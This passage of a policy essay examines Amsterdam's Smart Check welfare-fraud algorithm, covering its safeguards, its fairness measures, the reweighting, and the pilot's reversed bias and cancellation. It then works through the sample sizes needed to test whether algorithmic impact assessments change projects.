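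The safeguards went well beyond a form:

- The model used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid substitutes for them, such as postcodes.
- They chose a type of model whose reasoning people can follow more easily.
- The city consulted its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, all of which approved.
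- It completed a privacy assessment, the FRAIA (IAMA in Dutch) and other risk analyses, according to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the national register's entry for the model.
- Staff had to check every flagged application before a full investigation, and a different employee made the final decision on the benefit.

The city also presented the plan to its Participation Council, a group of 15 people that included benefit recipients and advocates. The council's comments led the developers to use fewer variables and drop age. But in March 2022, the council asked the city to stop the experiment because it affected people's fundamental rights. The council argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate, but the city continued the experiment.

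### Choosing a definition of fairness

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of those cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of the people they screened. Lighthouse Reports, one of the three news organisations, explains in its technical analysis that the labels also depended on earlier staff's judgement.

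In 2022, the city tested the model on recent applications, without consequences for the applicants. The results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants show how much depends on the definition of fairness:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants whom it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share it flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
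| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model appears to have treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures. On the last one, Dutch applicants fared worse because a flag against them was more likely to be a mistake. If the true share of problem applications differs between groups, improving one of these measures will generally make another worse. A reader therefore learns very little from an assessment that contains only the sentence "we tested for bias."

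Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one.

The developers then reweighted the training data. They reduced the influence of past cases in which non-Western applicants had needed an investigation and increased the influence of similar Western cases. For cases that had needed no investigation, they did the opposite. The gap between nationalities almost disappeared, and accuracy improved by 20% in internal tests. The developers did not try to correct other differences, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

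### The live pilot

The pilot ran in 2023, from April to July according to the register and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. City council members learned of the project only in March, after years of work. The model scored nearly 1,600 real applications.

| Comparison | First model | After reweighting | Live pilot | Caseworkers earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged more often | About equal | Dutch applicants wrongly flagged more often | Dutch applicants wrongly flagged more often |
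| Sex | Men 14% more likely to get a wrongful flag | Little change | Women 22% more likely | Women more likely |

The pilot also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and the model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted one. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city had set the threshold for flagging an application too low, which would have been easy to correct. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The model was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, but the city had not tested for that.

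The figure for women may partly reflect chance. Suppose that half of 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A 22% higher rate for women would mean that it wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men. If the model treated both sexes alike, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in six.

The project manager, Paul de Koning, acknowledged that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. He and some colleagues wanted about 12 more months to improve it. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a model with enormous bias, and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

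### Did the assessment work?

This was arguably a success, because the city decided in advance to test whether the model was fair and whether it was better than caseworkers, and stopped when it failed both tests. Many governments have learned of such failures only after years of full use. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which also involved a risk-profiling algorithm, the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years.

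But the written assessments did not stop Smart Check. The privacy assessment, the FRAIA and the consultants' review all came before the pilot, and the city treated them as reasons to proceed. The Participation Council had asked the city to stop 20 months before Groot Wassink ended the project. If an assessment is meant to prevent harm before real people are involved, Smart Check's assessment failed, because applicants faced investigations during the pilot based on a model that didn't work.

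Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thinks the problem was the project itself. He had warned that balancing the results by nationality could hide unfairness towards smaller groups, such as migrant women. He also asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. An assessment that starts with a finished proposal will rarely lead to a project that different.

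A live test and a decision-maker willing to act on it seem to have mattered most in combination. Assessment probably helped by establishing what to measure. Without group-by-group tests, the city might have noticed only the extra investigations. There is good evidence that the project changed, because consultation changed the variables and early testing changed the training data, and there is also good evidence that a decision changed.

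It is much less clear whether welfare applicants are better off. They avoided a faulty model, but the city went back to caseworkers, whose selections its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called the outcome "a bit like no decision". The city had spent the money without correcting the old process, and by June 2025 it had repeatedly postponed a promised report on the caseworkers' bias.

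Smart Check supports Selbst's second goal better than his first. The city kept its code, tests and documentation and released them when journalists asked, so other governments can learn from a failure that would otherwise have stayed private. The register entry is less useful. It was last changed in September 2025 and gives the model's status as "Out of use", but it omits why the city stopped and still lists the benefits the city expected before the pilot, including fairer treatment and better selection.

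TNO's *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026) describes a new Dutch guideline on profiling algorithms that 35 organisations helped to develop. The guideline covers both bias and effectiveness, but it is voluntary, so a city can still launch a model that fails on either.

### Why proof is scarce

Nobody knows what Amsterdam would have done without its assessments. Officials might have been just as careful with Smart Check if no rule or questionnaire had existed, because they had other reasons for caution. The childcare scandal had brought down the national government in 2021. Journalists requested the city's documents in January 2023 and published an investigation of Rotterdam's welfare algorithm that spring.

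According to Lighthouse Reports, even in the pilot the city couldn't compare the model with caseworkers over the same months, because the model fully replaced manual selection. The city had to rely on earlier figures for caseworkers, and the applicants might have changed since. The joint article, however, describes caseworkers reviewing the same applications as the model.

Plans can also change before anybody files a document. If a department removes a variable before writing its first draft, comparing drafts will not show the change. US environmental law encourages such early changes because a project whose effects have been reduced enough can go ahead after a short assessment, without a full impact statement. The rule has worked in these cases, but the evidence is that no full statement was needed.

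Assessments can also be credited with changes that happened for other reasons. In San José, a newspaper article appeared while the assessment was under way, and in Seattle an election interrupted the camera programme. Cities are most likely to assess controversial systems thoroughly, and these systems also attract journalists, campaigners and lawyers. If those people caused the changes, a simple comparison between assessed and unassessed projects would overstate the effect of assessment. The comparison could also understate any reduction in harm, because controversial systems are often more dangerous to begin with.

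### How many projects a test needs

Suppose that 20% of projects change substantially without an assessment, and that researchers want to detect a rise to 40%. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of finding the real one. For two equal groups, a standard formula gives the number of projects in each:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7) + 0.84 × √(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6)]² ÷ (0.4 − 0.2)² ≈ 81

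The 0.3 is the average of the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance. The researchers need about 162 projects in total. Seattle reviewed about four technologies a year, so it would need about 40 years. A grant programme with 35 projects a year would need almost five years and would have to leave half its projects unreviewed.

Doubling the share of projects that change, from 20% to 40%, is also a large effect. Researchers would need about 293 projects in each group to detect a rise from 20% to 30%. With only 20 in each, they would have roughly a one-in-four chance of detecting even the rise to 40%. A small study that finds no significant difference therefore can't show that assessments are useless.

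### A test that cities could run

No single city has enough projects, but a group of cities could share the work. The GovAI Coalition, with members in 900 public agencies, would be a natural place to recruit them. Suppose 36 cities agree to introduce the same assessment, and each plans two new AI systems a year. A lottery decides when each city starts:

| Group | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
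|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 cities | No assessment | Assessment | Assessment | Assessment |
| 12 cities | No assessment | No assessment | Assessment | Assessment |
| 12 cities | No assessment | No assessment | No assessment | Assessment |

This gives 288 projects, half of them with an assessment. The total has to be higher than 162 because projects in the same city share staff, lawyers and purchasing rules, so eight projects from one city provide less information than eight from different cities. If a tenth of the variation between projects comes from differences between cities, a simple comparison needs about 1.7 times as many projects, or 276. The number needed for a staggered start depends on how the researchers adjust for changes over time, and they should calculate it before the lottery.

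A staggered start makes the comparison fairer because a national scandal or a new law would also affect the cities that are still waiting. Every city eventually gets the assessment, which should make recruitment easier. Cities that are already legally required to assess their systems couldn't postpone their assessments for the test. The organisers should also exclude systems that are too dangerous to launch without a review. Cities that volunteer may be more conscientious than others, so the result might not apply to a city that assesses its systems reluctantly.

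The researchers would have to record each project before the assessment could influence it. In all 36 cities, a department would submit a one-page description when it first asks for money or contacts a vendor, and another at launch. It would also report projects it abandons. Two readers who don't know which cities had started assessments would compare the descriptions and check for changes on a list fixed in advance, such as a new appeal procedure, a removed data source or a narrower purpose. Writing the first description might make staff think harder about the project, but this would happen in every city.

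A city that can't join such a trial can still compare first and final drafts and ask staff to record the reason for every change. This costs little and can show which questions lead to changes, but not how many projects would have changed without the assessment. Changes to similar projects from the year before the rule would give a rough idea of that number.

To find out whether people are better off, the researchers would have to follow the systems after launch. For a fraud ranking, a city could recheck a random sample of claims, including ones the system didn't flag, and calculate the false-alarm rate for each group. Detecting a fall in that rate from 10% to 5% takes about 435 honest claims before the change and 435 after. A large benefits department could collect that many claims much sooner than researchers could collect 162 AI projects. It would learn whether a particular safeguard protects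 claimants, even if nobody can prove that the assessment led to the safeguard.
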